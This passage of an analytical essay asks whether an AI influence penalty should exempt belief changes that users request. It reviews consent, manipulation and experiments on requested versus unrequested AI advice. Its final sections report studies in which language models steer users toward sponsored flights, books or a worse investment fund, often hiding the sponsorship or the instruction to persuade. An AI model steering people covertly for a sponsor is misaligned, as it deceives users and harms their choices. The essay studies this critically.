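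So the argument must also assume that the system is serving the user's aim and not a rival one. This is easier to accept when the question is narrow, because the system then has few choices about how to answer. The argument would also be stronger if people judged advice more critically when they had asked for it, which experiments could test.

The two arguments lead to different conclusions in some ordinary cases. If Ana accepts the system's offer to talk about vitamins, she has consented, but the inquiry was hardly hers. A ten-year-old who asks how volcanoes work is pursuing her own inquiry, although many people would doubt that she can validly consent to much.

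### Persuasion and manipulation

Neither argument justifies deception. Lies about relevant matters invalidate consent, and a user who wanted the truth hasn't received it. The same goes for manipulation in reply to an ordinary question, though manipulation is harder to define.

AI researchers often use two definitions that Kong (2025), in *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI*, takes from earlier papers. Rational persuasion influences people through reason, evidence and sound argument. Manipulation influences them covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how they make decisions. Philosophers have found counterexamples to most definitions like these. If manipulation has to be hidden, nagging and guilt trips don't count, because they are usually obvious. If it is a kind of trickery, peer pressure doesn't count. If it is a kind of pressure, the definition leaves out Iago, who manipulates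 Othello mainly by raising false suspicions. And if every influence other than rational argument is manipulation, dressing up for an interview counts as manipulating the employer.

For a penalty, it may be enough to define manipulation broadly, as influence that bypasses a person's judgment or exploits weaknesses in it instead of giving reasons. This definition covers both Iago's deception of Othello and a friend's nagging. A designer would have to use examples to settle the many borderline cases.

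Someone might also knowingly ask for manipulation. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that an autonomous person would not always reject it, and points to courtship, which often involves a fair amount. Her opponents could reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation suggests, that manipulation an autonomous person would agree to is not the wrongful sort. A user who writes "do whatever it takes to make me finish my thesis" has arguably agreed to some tactics that Ana, who asked about medicines, has not.

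### Hard cases

Suppose a user writes "talk me out of smoking". In one respect her consent is better informed than Ana's, because she knows which conclusion the system will argue for. She also wants to want cigarettes less, which is the kind of preference that interests Ashton and Franklin. But her request doesn't make clear which methods she has agreed to. Graphic pictures of the damage appeal to fear, but they are not obviously manipulative, even if they teach her nothing new. Mockery is more troubling. Most people would condemn a doctor who mocked a patient's smell to goad him into quitting, possibly because the pressure undermines his freedom to decide whether to quit. That reason applies less to this user, who has already decided, and would apply even less if she had asked to be mocked.

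The case is different if the system uses false statistics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a similar case, in which a woman has resolved to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into keeping her resolution. The manipulation may be right on balance, but an honest way to help would have been better. There are honest ways to argue against smoking, so a lack of alternatives can't excuse inventing figures.

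A week later the same user writes "leave me alone, I'm having a cigarette". Ethicists find it fairly easy to accept arrangements that a person can cancel, and some think nobody can give up the right to withdraw consent to bodily intrusion. If the same is true of persuasion, the exemption ends when she tells the system to stop, which is also when she had wanted its help. She could partly solve this by saying at the outset that the system may remind her once after she refuses.

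The inquiry and consent arguments differ more clearly when a user who has just quarrelled with her sister says, "Tell me I'm right." She isn't inquiring into anything, so the inquiry argument doesn't support her request. The consent argument might, because people can waive some of their rights to information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consent raises the case of a patient who asks her doctor to lie if the prognosis is hopeless, and leaves open whether she may.

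Requested flattery also gives the user no reason to feel more confident if she remembers that the system agreed with her because she told it to. It can raise her confidence only if she forgets why the system agreed, which comes close to covert influence in Colburn's sense, except that she arranged it herself. The system can say that quarrels with sisters are miserable, which may be what she wanted, but a change in her belief about who was right should not be exempt from the penalty unless the system has grounds for it.

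Consent must be voluntary, and requests made in distress may not be. A woman wakes at night with chest pain, has nobody to call, and asks the system whether she might be having a heart attack. One proposal is that consent fails when the offer itself unfairly takes options away. This is better than some philosophers' view that a lack of decent alternatives makes consent involuntary, which absurdly implies that a dying patient could not validly consent to the only drug that would save her if it had nasty side effects. The woman's request counts as consent under the proposal, and the system should answer it. Consent is more doubtful when a lonely user asks a companion chatbot whether her friends are worth keeping, if the chatbot has spent months discouraging her from seeing them.

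Ordinary dependence lies between these. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, describes a woman who confides in a chatbot as she would in an old friend, and notes that users can feel grief when an update changes the software. Medical ethicists distrust consent in dependent relationships. If a doctor invites her own patient to join her study, he may fear that refusing will affect his care, and many people think this fear undermines his consent even if the doctor gave him no cause for it. The worry applies more when a user accepts a chatbot's suggestions than when she asks it questions, since she has no need to ask about her medicines to please it. It would be reasonable to keep the exemption for factual answers to dependent users and to be much stricter when such a user agrees to let the system persuade her of something that will affect the rest of her life.

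A user who asks for a belief change waives only their own complaint about it. Suppose a man asks where his former wife now lives. Even if he is competent, well informed and under no pressure, and a true answer would tell him exactly what he wanted to know, she would still have a serious complaint. This is a weak objection to the exemption, which removes only the penalty for influencing him. The system needs a separate reason not to help a stalker with or without the exemption, because an influence penalty ignores what the belief is about.

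Some people get a true answer and wish they hadn't. Suppose a woman asks the system to interpret a genetic test and learns that she will probably develop an incurable disease. Her regret does not make her consent invalid, since she knew that the news might be bad. But she can't withdraw from knowing the way a research participant can leave a trial, so any protection has to come before the answer. Ashton and Franklin point to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content before they watch it. For a genetic test, the system would have to give the same warning whatever the result was, because asking "are you sure you want to know?" only when the news was bad would reveal the result.

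Some knowledge might also change what a person values, so that she can't judge beforehand whether she will be glad to have it. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls such changes transformative experiences. Nobody can fully meet the information condition in these cases, and the system can do little more than tell the user that.

### A warning nobody requested

Influence can also be justified without a request, so a rule that exempts only requested changes is clearly incomplete. Suppose a household assistant is helping a man with a recipe when its sensor detects a gas leak. It warns him, and the probability he assigns to a leak rises from 0.01 to 0.95, a change of 4.18 nats. He didn't ask about gas, so the exemption doesn't apply and the whole change is penalized. If λ is 1 and the reward for helping is also 1, the system scores higher by continuing with the recipe than by warning him.

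The philosopher Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as the vice of trying too hard, or in the wrong ways, to influence other people. The opposite vice is doing too little to influence them, such as failing to offer useful advice or letting a guest drive home drunk. An influence penalty that exempts requested belief changes discourages the first vice but does nothing about the second.

Someone who wants to base everything on consent can say that the man would have asked about gas if he had known there was a reason to. Doctors reason similarly when they treat unconscious patients. Critics call this presumed consent a fiction, and they are right that the patient hasn't actually agreed to anything. It is more defensible as a claim about what she would agree to if she could. The man in the kitchen would certainly agree to a warning about gas. But the same reasoning could lead a system that sells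 vitamins, or its designers, to conclude too easily that customers would have wanted to hear about the vitamins.

It seems safer to admit that the harm a warning prevents is what justifies it, and to write a separate exception for serious and imminent dangers that the user probably doesn't know about. If the user has already refused such warnings, whether the exception still applies depends on who is in danger. A competent Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion that would save his life, so an adult can presumably refuse warnings about his own health, but he can't refuse a gas leak warning on behalf of the people upstairs.

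### Whether only the quality of the influence matters

A critic can fairly conclude that asking is irrelevant, since false reassurance is wrong even though Ana asked for an answer, and the gas warning is right even though nobody asked for it. On this rival view, influence is acceptable if the system tells the truth, persuades by giving reasons, and is open about what it is doing, so a designer should penalise only falsehood, manipulation and concealment. Honest answers would then need no exemption, because they would incur no penalty.

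Some of the philosophical work on manipulation favours the critic. Robert Noggle holds that manipulation is bad because it induces mistakes, and it can do so even when the victim asked a question first. Sophie Gibert's view that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right helps the critic less than it appears to, because people can often waive their rights by consenting.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) applies a version of the quality standard. Hewitt and colleagues randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to policy topics. Three quarters discussed their topic with one of six language models, and the rest talked to a model about travel. They then compared the changes in opinion on 65 proposals with those in earlier deliberative polls, in which random samples of citizens read balanced material, debated in small groups and questioned experts. Opinions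 tended to move in the same direction as in the polls after the policy conversations, but not after the travel conversations. Hewitt and colleagues take this as evidence that the models' influence was broadly desirable. However, the participants had not chosen their topics, and the measure doesn't account for whether they wanted to discuss them.

The study also shows how hard it is to measure quality. Opinions became less spread out after the polls but slightly more spread out after the conversations with models, though the difference from the travel group was not statistically significant. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. They also point out that a model might inform people better than a poll did, and that it would be wrong to mark it down for this. The same difficulty arose with a trustworthy neutral answer.

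Defenders of the exemption can accept all of this and still argue that asking settles which subjects the system may raise. Suppose that whenever Ana asks about her pills, the system adds an honest, well-reasoned and well-sourced case for becoming a vegetarian, and hides nothing. This meets the quality standard, but Ana can reasonably complain that she came to ask about her pills. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a similar case, in which a man keeps offering rational arguments to someone who has made it clear that they are unwelcome. His influence is excessive but not manipulative. A system with millions of users could do more than annoy them if it were free to pick the subject. It could strongly influence what people think about, and by choosing which truths to volunteer, it could change their opinions without saying anything false.

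The critic is partly right. The persistent arguer is at fault because his listener told him to stop, which shows that refusing matters but not that asking does. Friends often bring up new subjects, and few people would want them to wait for a question. Perhaps the system should also be free to raise any subject until the user objects, but that is fair only where objecting is easy. Ana can't rule out a subject she hasn't thought of, and by the time she objects she has already read the argument. The critic's rule seems right for a friend, but the defender's rule is the more sensible default for a system that may score higher by changing her mind, with an exception for the gas leak.

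Asking also has a practical advantage, because anyone with the transcript can usually see whether the user raised a subject, whereas nobody has a general test for balance. Alan Wertheimer has similarly suggested that requiring consent uniformly in medical research may make sense because we are bad at telling in advance when consent matters. Whether the user asked could likewise be a rough but checkable rule, provided the system can't produce the requests itself.

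If both sides are partly right, the designer needs two penalties. The first applies when the system raises a subject the user did not, and is waived if the user asks about it. The second applies to falsehood, concealment and manipulation, whether or not the user asked. This is a better rule than a single penalty on all belief change, but it loses much of the single penalty's appeal because someone must now define bad influence.

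## Experiments comparing requested and unrequested AI advice

People may well judge advice more critically when they have asked for it, which would support the argument from inquiry. Ana has a question in mind when she reads the reply, so she might notice if it made no sense, whereas she might accept without question advice that appeared on her screen unrequested. But people usually ask because they don't know the answer, which makes a wrong one hard to spot. Several experiments bear on whether asking protects people from bad advice, though few were designed to test exactly that.

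### Wrong answers about films

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Each participant answered the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the Italian animation *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. The AI advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that almost always got these questions wrong, which let the experiments test whether advice misleads people. The results show how people respond to bad advice, not how often current systems give it, since stronger models such as GPT-5.5 often answered the questions correctly.

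In Study 1a (314 people), participants without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, and those who could consult the AI declined 6 per cent. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so Study 1b (310 people) used pre-recorded wrong answers, and the rates of declining were 44 and 3 per cent. Study 2 (812 people) also asked participants to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. When no money depended on the answers, average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it, although the share of correct answers fell from 28 to 10 per cent. In all three studies, the AI's answer appeared only if the participant asked for it, so asking for advice doesn't stop people from accepting wrong answers.

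Exempting requested belief changes might still help somewhat if unrequested advice misleads people even more. Marcoccia and colleagues' best evidence on this is the comparison of Study 3 (843 people), in which the AI again answered on request, with Study 4 (853 people), in which its answer appeared automatically beside every question. Each study randomly assigned participants to have the AI or not, and to have money at stake or not. With stakes, a correct answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one lost 10 cents, and declining to answer cost nothing.

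| Share of questions | Study 3, no stakes | Study 4, no stakes | Study 3, stakes | Study 4, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined, without AI | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Declined, with AI | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Correct, without AI | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Correct, with AI | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

In both studies, the AI reduced the rate of declining by about the same amount whether or not people had to ask for its advice. Without stakes, the rate fell by 30 percentage points when people had to ask and 34 when they did not. With stakes, it fell by 33 and 32 points, respectively.

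Participants who had to ask for advice got slightly more answers right, but they also saw less of the bad advice. On average, they asked for advice on 5.27 of the six questions without stakes and 4.53 with stakes. If they had done as well as people without AI on the questions they didn't ask about, and as badly as the Study 4 participants on the rest, they would have got about 10% of the questions right without stakes and 17% with stakes. The actual figures were 11% and 16%. This calculation is rough, because people probably skipped the AI on questions they thought they knew, but it suggests that being more careful with advice they had asked for explains little of the improvement.

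Marcoccia and colleagues made this comparison across two studies and did not randomly assign people between them. The designs were otherwise the same, and the groups without AI behaved similarly, so a large hidden difference between the samples seems unlikely. The studies could still have missed a small protective effect. The requests were also very slight, since participants only had to select an option next to a question someone else had written. Ana's question about her own pills would take more thought, and she would probably care more about the answer.

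When money was at stake, participants in Study 3 asked the AI less often and got more answers right, but they still weren't careful enough. Under the payment rule, those who could ask the AI would have lost about 6 cents per question on average, compared with half a cent for those without AI. In Study 4, where the advice appeared automatically, the loss was about 6.5 cents.

Film details are an extreme case because participants could barely check the answers in their heads. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used questions that people could check. Their three experiments gave 1,372 people an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of short puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Participants could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton, a Wharton business school publication, that they did so more than half the time. When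 the researchers had arranged for its answer to be wrong, people who consulted it adopted that answer over 80 per cent of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem when people used a language model to search for information. When the model was right, their decisions were about as accurate as those of people using ordinary search, but when it was wrong, they relied on it too much. Colour-coded highlighting helped them notice the errors.

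These people had all asked for the information that misled them, so a designer shouldn't assume that asking makes users vigilant. This is a reason to keep the full penalty for falsehood and manipulation when the user has asked.

### Seeing less advice or judging it better

By contrast, *To Solicit or Not to Solicit?* (Nair, Gressel and colleagues, 2025), a large randomised study of different ways of delivering AI help, found that people who received help only on request engaged with it more critically than people who received it unasked. Some of the help was misleading, and it misled the first group less often. The abstract gives no sample size or effect sizes, so the difference could be large or slight.

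People who have to ask for help may also see less of it. Suppose wrong advice convinces 80 per cent of the people who read it, whether or not they asked, and people in an on-request group ask half the time. Wrong advice would then mislead 40 per cent of that group and 80 per cent of a group that always saw it, even though asking had made nobody more careful. Nair and colleagues report more critical engagement, which suggests that reduced exposure is not the whole explanation, but it could be much of it.

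If people are safer only because they see less advice, that is a good reason for a system to wait until someone asks, but it doesn't justify relaxing the penalty once they have asked, because they will then see the advice.

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, compared requested and unrequested AI advice in a single experiment. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them false, and asked some participants which ones they believed and others which ones they would share. Within each group, they randomly assigned some people to see a ChatGPT fact-check under every headline and others to see it only if they clicked. The outcome was discernment, the proportion of true headlines that people believed minus the proportion of false headlines they believed.

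Discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower among people who saw all the fact-checks, and 0.27 points lower among people who could choose whether to see them, than among people who saw none. Neither difference was statistically significant. Much of the gap between the first two groups could be because people with a choice opened only 21.6 of the 40 fact-checks on average. If each fact-check lowered discernment by the same amount in both groups, discernment would have been about 2.4 points lower among people with a choice, well within the margin of error.

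The fact-checks came from ChatGPT 3.5, an old model that was unsure about 13 of the 20 true headlines and wrongly called another four false. Among people who saw every fact-check, belief in those four fell by almost 13 points. This comparison gives no clear evidence that choosing to see the fact-checks made people safer, though a randomised one with a current model would be more informative.

### Voluntary and compulsory questions

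The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), an organisation that studies how people make decisions, compared optional requests for AI advice with compulsory ones. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 3,793 British and American adults worked through scenarios designed to trigger familiar biases. One group had no AI, and another could choose to open a chat with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A further group had to send the chatbot at least one message before they could answer each question. BIT calls this group "Shown LLM", although its members did not receive advice without asking for it.

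Four of the scenarios measured how much an irrelevant detail changed people's answers:

- **Sunk cost.** Participants chose between a hotel room they had already paid for and a better room that was free. BIT varied how much of the hotel's price they had already paid.
- **Outcome bias.** A taxi driver took the more reliable route to the airport. BIT varied whether the passenger caught the flight, then asked which route to take next time.
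- **Anchoring.** Participants saw a random number, either 100 or 50,000, before estimating how many babies are born in the United States each day.
- **Decoy.** Participants chose between magazine subscriptions. For half of them, BIT added an option that was clearly worse than another at the same price.

The table shows how much the detail changed the answers in each group.

| Bias | No AI | Optional chatbot | Compulsory message |
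|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost (percentage points choosing the hotel) | 29 | 23 | 16 |
| Outcome bias (percentage points choosing the worse route) | 32 | 26 | 10 |
| Anchoring (median estimate of births) | 24,000 | about 10,000 | about 2,000 |
| Decoy (percentage points giving up the cheap subscription) | 10 | 18 | 30 |

Compulsory use had the largest effects, both in reducing the first three biases and in increasing the decoy effect. BIT's own tests suggest that the direction of the effect depended on the quality of the chatbot's advice. The chatbot gave logical advice about the hotel room, but its advice about the subscriptions was incoherent. It could correctly identify the decoy and then recommend the option that the decoy makes look attractive. Greater exposure would explain why compulsory use had larger effects in both directions, because the figures for the optional group include people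 who never opened the chat.

In another group, participants also had to send a message, but BIT had instructed the chatbot to reply with questions that encouraged reflection instead of giving answers. None of the four biases in the table changed significantly compared with having no AI. If asking a question were enough to make people think harder, this group should have shown some improvement, so the effects in the other compulsory group seem to have come from the chatbot's answers.

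Uneven dropout weakens all of these comparisons. Of the people who started, 94 per cent finished without AI, 83 per cent with the optional chatbot, 70 per cent with the compulsory one and 65 per cent with the reflective one. The chatbot took up to ten seconds to reply, which made the compulsory versions slower. People who finished were younger on average than those who left, more likely to have above-median incomes and less likely to have a job. BIT calculated that some effects could shrink substantially or even reverse if the people who left had differed from the rest in the way most damaging to the results.

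A compulsory question also poorly represents the kind of request that would justify an exemption. Neither the consent argument nor the inquiry argument applies to someone who types a message only because a survey won't continue without it.

### Who chooses to ask

People who choose to ask for advice differ from people who don't, and requested advice covers different topics from unrequested advice. A simple comparison of the two can therefore overstate or understate the effect of asking.

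Some people ask AI for advice because they would rather not decide. *Passing the Buck to AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants judged statements about nutrition for a pamphlet and could look at ChatGPT's decisions and explanations. The more a participant tended to leave decisions to others, the more likely they were to look at ChatGPT's decisions and the less time they spent on its explanations. More vigilant decision-makers spent longer on the explanations. If this pattern is common, many of the people who ask most often are also those who check least, and a rule that treats every request as a sign of active inquiry will misclassify them.

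People also tend to ask for advice when a task is hard. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, participants could request an AI's rating of how similar two faces were. They did so in only 12.6 per cent of cases and performed worse in those cases than in the others, mainly when the rating was correct. This is probably because they asked about the pairs they found difficult, rather than because correct advice made them worse at recognising faces. The study found no significant difference in overall performance between its two ways of presenting the advice, and no sign that the effect of wrong advice depended on the presentation.

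DeVerna and colleagues let some participants choose whether to see a fact-check. Those who opened it believed false headlines 29 percentage points more often than those who didn't, even when the fact-check correctly called the headline false. The text probably didn't cause this, because belief in false headlines didn't rise significantly among participants who had to see every fact-check. People may have checked headlines they already half believed, or more credulous people may have opened more fact-checks. DeVerna and colleagues warn that this comparison can't show cause and effect.

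Unrequested help can also put people off. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, argue that such help threatens people's view of themselves as competent, which makes them less willing to accept it. They tested this in two experiments, with 761 and 571 people, using hypothetical work situations. Their theory implies that asking for help could make people *more* open to influence, since they have less reason to resent help they asked for. That openness is good only if the help is right, and the experiments measured willingness to accept help in imagined situations, so they don't show how often bad advice misleads people.

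### Difficulty and the form of the answer

A person's prior knowledge probably matters more than whether they asked for advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which combined 346 results from 53 articles, found that people move on average 39 per cent of the way from their own estimate towards an adviser's. They gave advice more weight when the right answer was uncertain and they had no particular information about the adviser's quality. In the film experiments, participants knew little and deferred heavily. People might be much better at rejecting bad advice about subjects they know, and asking might then help by bringing that knowledge to mind. Shaw and Nave's puzzles are some evidence against this, because participants could have worked out the answers but often didn't.

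Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, measured belief change more finely, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their 304 participants rated how likely a factual claim was to be true, or how far they agreed with an opinion, before and after reading an AI response. Wu and colleagues varied how detailed the response was and how confident it sounded. On the factual claims, where the AI was always right, the share of participants' answers that agreed with it rose from 63.3 to 80 per cent. On the opinions, where the AI took a random side, agreement rose from 50 to 65.2 per cent.

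Detailed responses moved beliefs about 4 points more on the scale than brief ones did, after adjusting for other factors. Neutral responses shifted beliefs by an average of 15.6 points, compared with 13.2 for highly confident responses and 10.6 for hesitant ones. Confident responses were no better than hesitant ones at making people switch sides. Weakly held beliefs moved the most, which fits the idea that a lack of knowledge leaves people open to influence.

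Nobody in this experiment asked for the AI's view, so it can't show whether a request would have changed these effects. It does show that two replies with the same conclusion can move a belief by different amounts because of how they are written. An exemption for requested belief changes would excuse both changes equally. Users who ask for the AI's view often lack a firm opinion, and people without one changed their beliefs most in this experiment.

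### When asking informs people

Most of these experiments used deliberately wrong advice, so they could easily make asking for advice look worse than it is. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, studied more ordinary use in trials with 2,858 British residents. In the main trial, 1,147 people rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of these topics with either a chatbot or a search engine and rated the statements again. The chatbots were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and a Mistral model.

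Doing research made people believe true statements more and false statements less, and the benefit was similar for chatbots and search engines. The estimated effect of doing research was 0.26, and using a chatbot instead of a search engine changed it by 0.02 (95 per cent interval −0.09 to 0.13). Luettgau and colleagues had decided in advance to treat effects between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible. The usual test of equivalence requires the whole interval to fall inside that range, and theirs extends beyond it on both sides, so although the trial found no difference, it can't rule out a small one.

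The other 1,711 people took part in a study of GPT-4o in which some versions of the model were instructed to argue for a randomly chosen side or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction detectably changed what people learned. That is reassuring about requested information, but it doesn't generalise to all biased AI. In an experiment described by Scientific American, biased autocomplete suggestions shifted people's attitudes even after a warning.

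These results are the best evidence here for an exemption, because they show a real benefit that a penalty on all belief change would discourage. But participants wrote their own questions about topics the researchers had assigned. Besides making their beliefs more accurate, researching the topics made participants agree more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones, by about the same amount with a chatbot as with a search engine. Some of that shift may follow from the facts they learned, and the exemption would cover that part. Any shift that came from how the material was framed would still count towards the penalty, and the trial can't separate the two.

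### What a decisive experiment would randomise

Part of the disagreement may come from what researchers measure. According to *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review of the field, it is unclear whether different measures of advice-taking give the same results. Someone who asked for advice might accept a wrong answer just as often as someone who didn't, but hold it less firmly. Marcoccia and colleagues couldn't have detected this because they measured confidence only in Study 2, where all the advice was on request. An influence penalty would be larger for the more firmly held belief. If two people start at 0.5 and both accept the same wrong answer, one at 0.75 and the other at 0.95, their beliefs move by 0.13 and 0.49 nats.

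Some studies already vary whether people ask for AI help. *A Cognitive Framework for Strategic AI Communication* (2025) compared no AI, AI on request and unprompted pop-ups among 198 people judging patterns in moving grids, though its purpose was to learn when people turn off an annoying assistant. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to a standing instruction. Its 66 participants solved sliding-block puzzles and got help either by pressing a button or by setting a timer beforehand that triggered help whenever they had been idle for long enough. Performance was similar, and people who used the timer viewed the AI more positively. Because the help was always optimal, the study can't show which arrangement would protect people from bad help.

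A decisive experiment would need to show people the same advice equally often whether or not they could ask for it. Every participant would first give an answer and a confidence rating. The researchers would then ask a randomly chosen half whether they wanted to see the AI's advice. In both halves, a coin toss would decide whether the advice appeared, regardless of what anyone had chosen, and a second toss would decide whether it was right or wrong. The wording and the delay would be identical.

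Comparing people who saw wrong advice in each half would show whether having a choice makes people more careful. In the half with a choice, some of the people who wanted advice would see it and others would lose the coin toss, and comparing these two groups would show how much harm wrong advice does to people who wanted it. The same comparison would work for people who had said no.

No experiment can randomise whether people want advice. BIT could make people send a message but couldn't make them curious, and people shown advice they have just refused might reject it out of annoyance. Shaw argued in an interview with PsyPost that showing people an AI answer in a hypothetical scenario is different from letting them decide whether, when and how to consult a live assistant. A second version of the experiment could therefore let people type their own questions to a live system, and randomise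 only whether its answers were correct.

The experiment would have to be large. To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 80 to 75 per cent in how often people accept wrong advice, it would need about 1,100 people in each group who see wrong advice. Only a quarter of the participants would see wrong advice, so the total would be about 8,800 if each person answered one question, and fewer if they answered several. The researchers should also measure related beliefs, because the exemption covers only what the user asked about. In Ana's case, they would ask what she thinks of the vitamins as well as whether she thinks her medicines interact.

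## Steering inside an answer the user asked for

In most of those experiments, nobody stood to gain when a participant accepted wrong advice. An exemption also has to work when the system, or the company that runs it, benefits if the user reaches a particular conclusion. Such a system can slant its answer to the user's question without bringing up a new subject.

Language models from early 2026 often did this with little encouragement. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models help simulated users book flights. The instructions named some airlines as sponsors and encouraged, but did not require, the models to favour them. When a user asked for a recommendation, the model could suggest a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended it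 28 per cent of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast 83 per cent.

### An experiment with sponsored books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how this kind of steering affects people. In two preregistered experiments, 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks each chose one to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books each person saw as sponsored, and only one group was told about the sponsorship before choosing. Some participants used a search engine, and the rest talked to one of five chatbots, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

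| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
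| Chatbot tried to persuade and hid that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time. Talking to a chatbot instead of searching made little difference to how often people picked one unless the chatbot tried to persuade them. The results did not differ significantly between the five models. Persuasion was a good deal less effective when the chatbots hid it, but it still worked better than listing sponsored books first.

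Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero, and these zeros are the main reason the scores are low. Only 22.3 per cent of those who faced open persuasion without labels reported any bias, but the books they named were usually sponsored.

People who saw the labels chose sponsored books 5.7 percentage points less often, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the standard errors are compatible with anything from a slight increase to a fall of about 12 points. Salvi and colleagues also did not randomly assign people to the two versions, since they ran the unlabelled one in January and the labelled one in February. The labels may have helped somewhat, but more than half of the people who saw them still chose a sponsored book.

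Before the debriefing, participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no significant difference between groups. The researchers then told everyone which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. In the three persuasion groups, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. Most people stood by their choice, but the sponsored books were chosen at random from lists of popular titles, so a reader steered towards one probably lost little. The experiment is therefore much better evidence of how far chatbots can steer people than of how much the steering harms them.

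All of these participants wanted a book, and those with a chatbot had asked for its recommendations but not for a sponsor's sales pitch. If consent covers an act only under a certain description, agreeing to hear which book would suit you does not cover such a pitch. People who saw the warning and labels, which should have fixed this problem, changed their minds after the debriefing as often as those who hadn't. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people took the label as a fact about the book and did not connect it with the chatbot's arguments.

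Suppose a reader gives each of five books a probability of 0.2 of suiting her best. After a slanted reply, she gives the sponsored book 0.6 and each of the others 0.1, a change of 0.38 nats. She asked which book would suit her best, so the chain-rule split exempts the whole change. If a neutral answer would have left her probabilities unchanged, the neutral-answer comparison penalises the whole change. The two rules differ less for some ways of steering than for others.

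### Choosing which facts to mention

A system can mislead users without saying anything false, for example by naming only the newspaper shop that pays to be mentioned. In the flight-booking tests, Qwen 3 Next left out prices in about a quarter of the comparisons that would have made the sponsored flight look bad. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended sponsored flights less often than most models, but it failed to disclose the sponsorship 98 per cent of the time.

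Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, studied advice on a question with a right answer. Participants decided how much to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index. Fund A charged 2 units for each purchase and took 9 per cent of the final value. Fund B charged 6 units and took 3 per cent. For an investment of x per period, the payout was:

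payout = (x − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee) × market growth

Market growth is the same for both funds, so it doesn't affect which is better. Someone who invests 100 gets 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 from Fund B and 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 from Fund A, each multiplied by growth. Someone who invests 40 gets more from Fund A (34.6) than from Fund B (33.0), before the same multiplication. The two funds return the same amount on an investment of about 67.

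The adviser was a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, which picked the better fund 99 per cent of the time when the researchers asked it neutrally. In the experiment, they told it to steer each investor subtly towards a randomly chosen fund and never to admit this. Without advice, 63.7 per cent of investors chose the better fund. The table gives the share who did so with advice.

| Adviser | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the worse fund |
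|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the investor's bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary person on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The same chatbot could therefore raise the share of good choices by over 20 percentage points or cut it by almost 30. It steered investors more strongly than ordinary people paid on commission did. Only 200 investors had professional advisers, which is too few for a firm comparison.

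Each fund was cheaper on one of two fees, so the chatbot could argue for either fund without saying anything false. It discussed the fees in 91 per cent of conversations. Investors could already see both fees, so the chatbot presumably steered them more by dwelling on one fee than by hiding the other.

The investors' question had two possible answers, one for each fund, and the chain-rule split would exempt a shift towards either, including the worse one. Exempting only true answers would solve the problem here, because anyone can calculate which fund pays more. It wouldn't help with the books, where no calculation shows which one a reader should choose.

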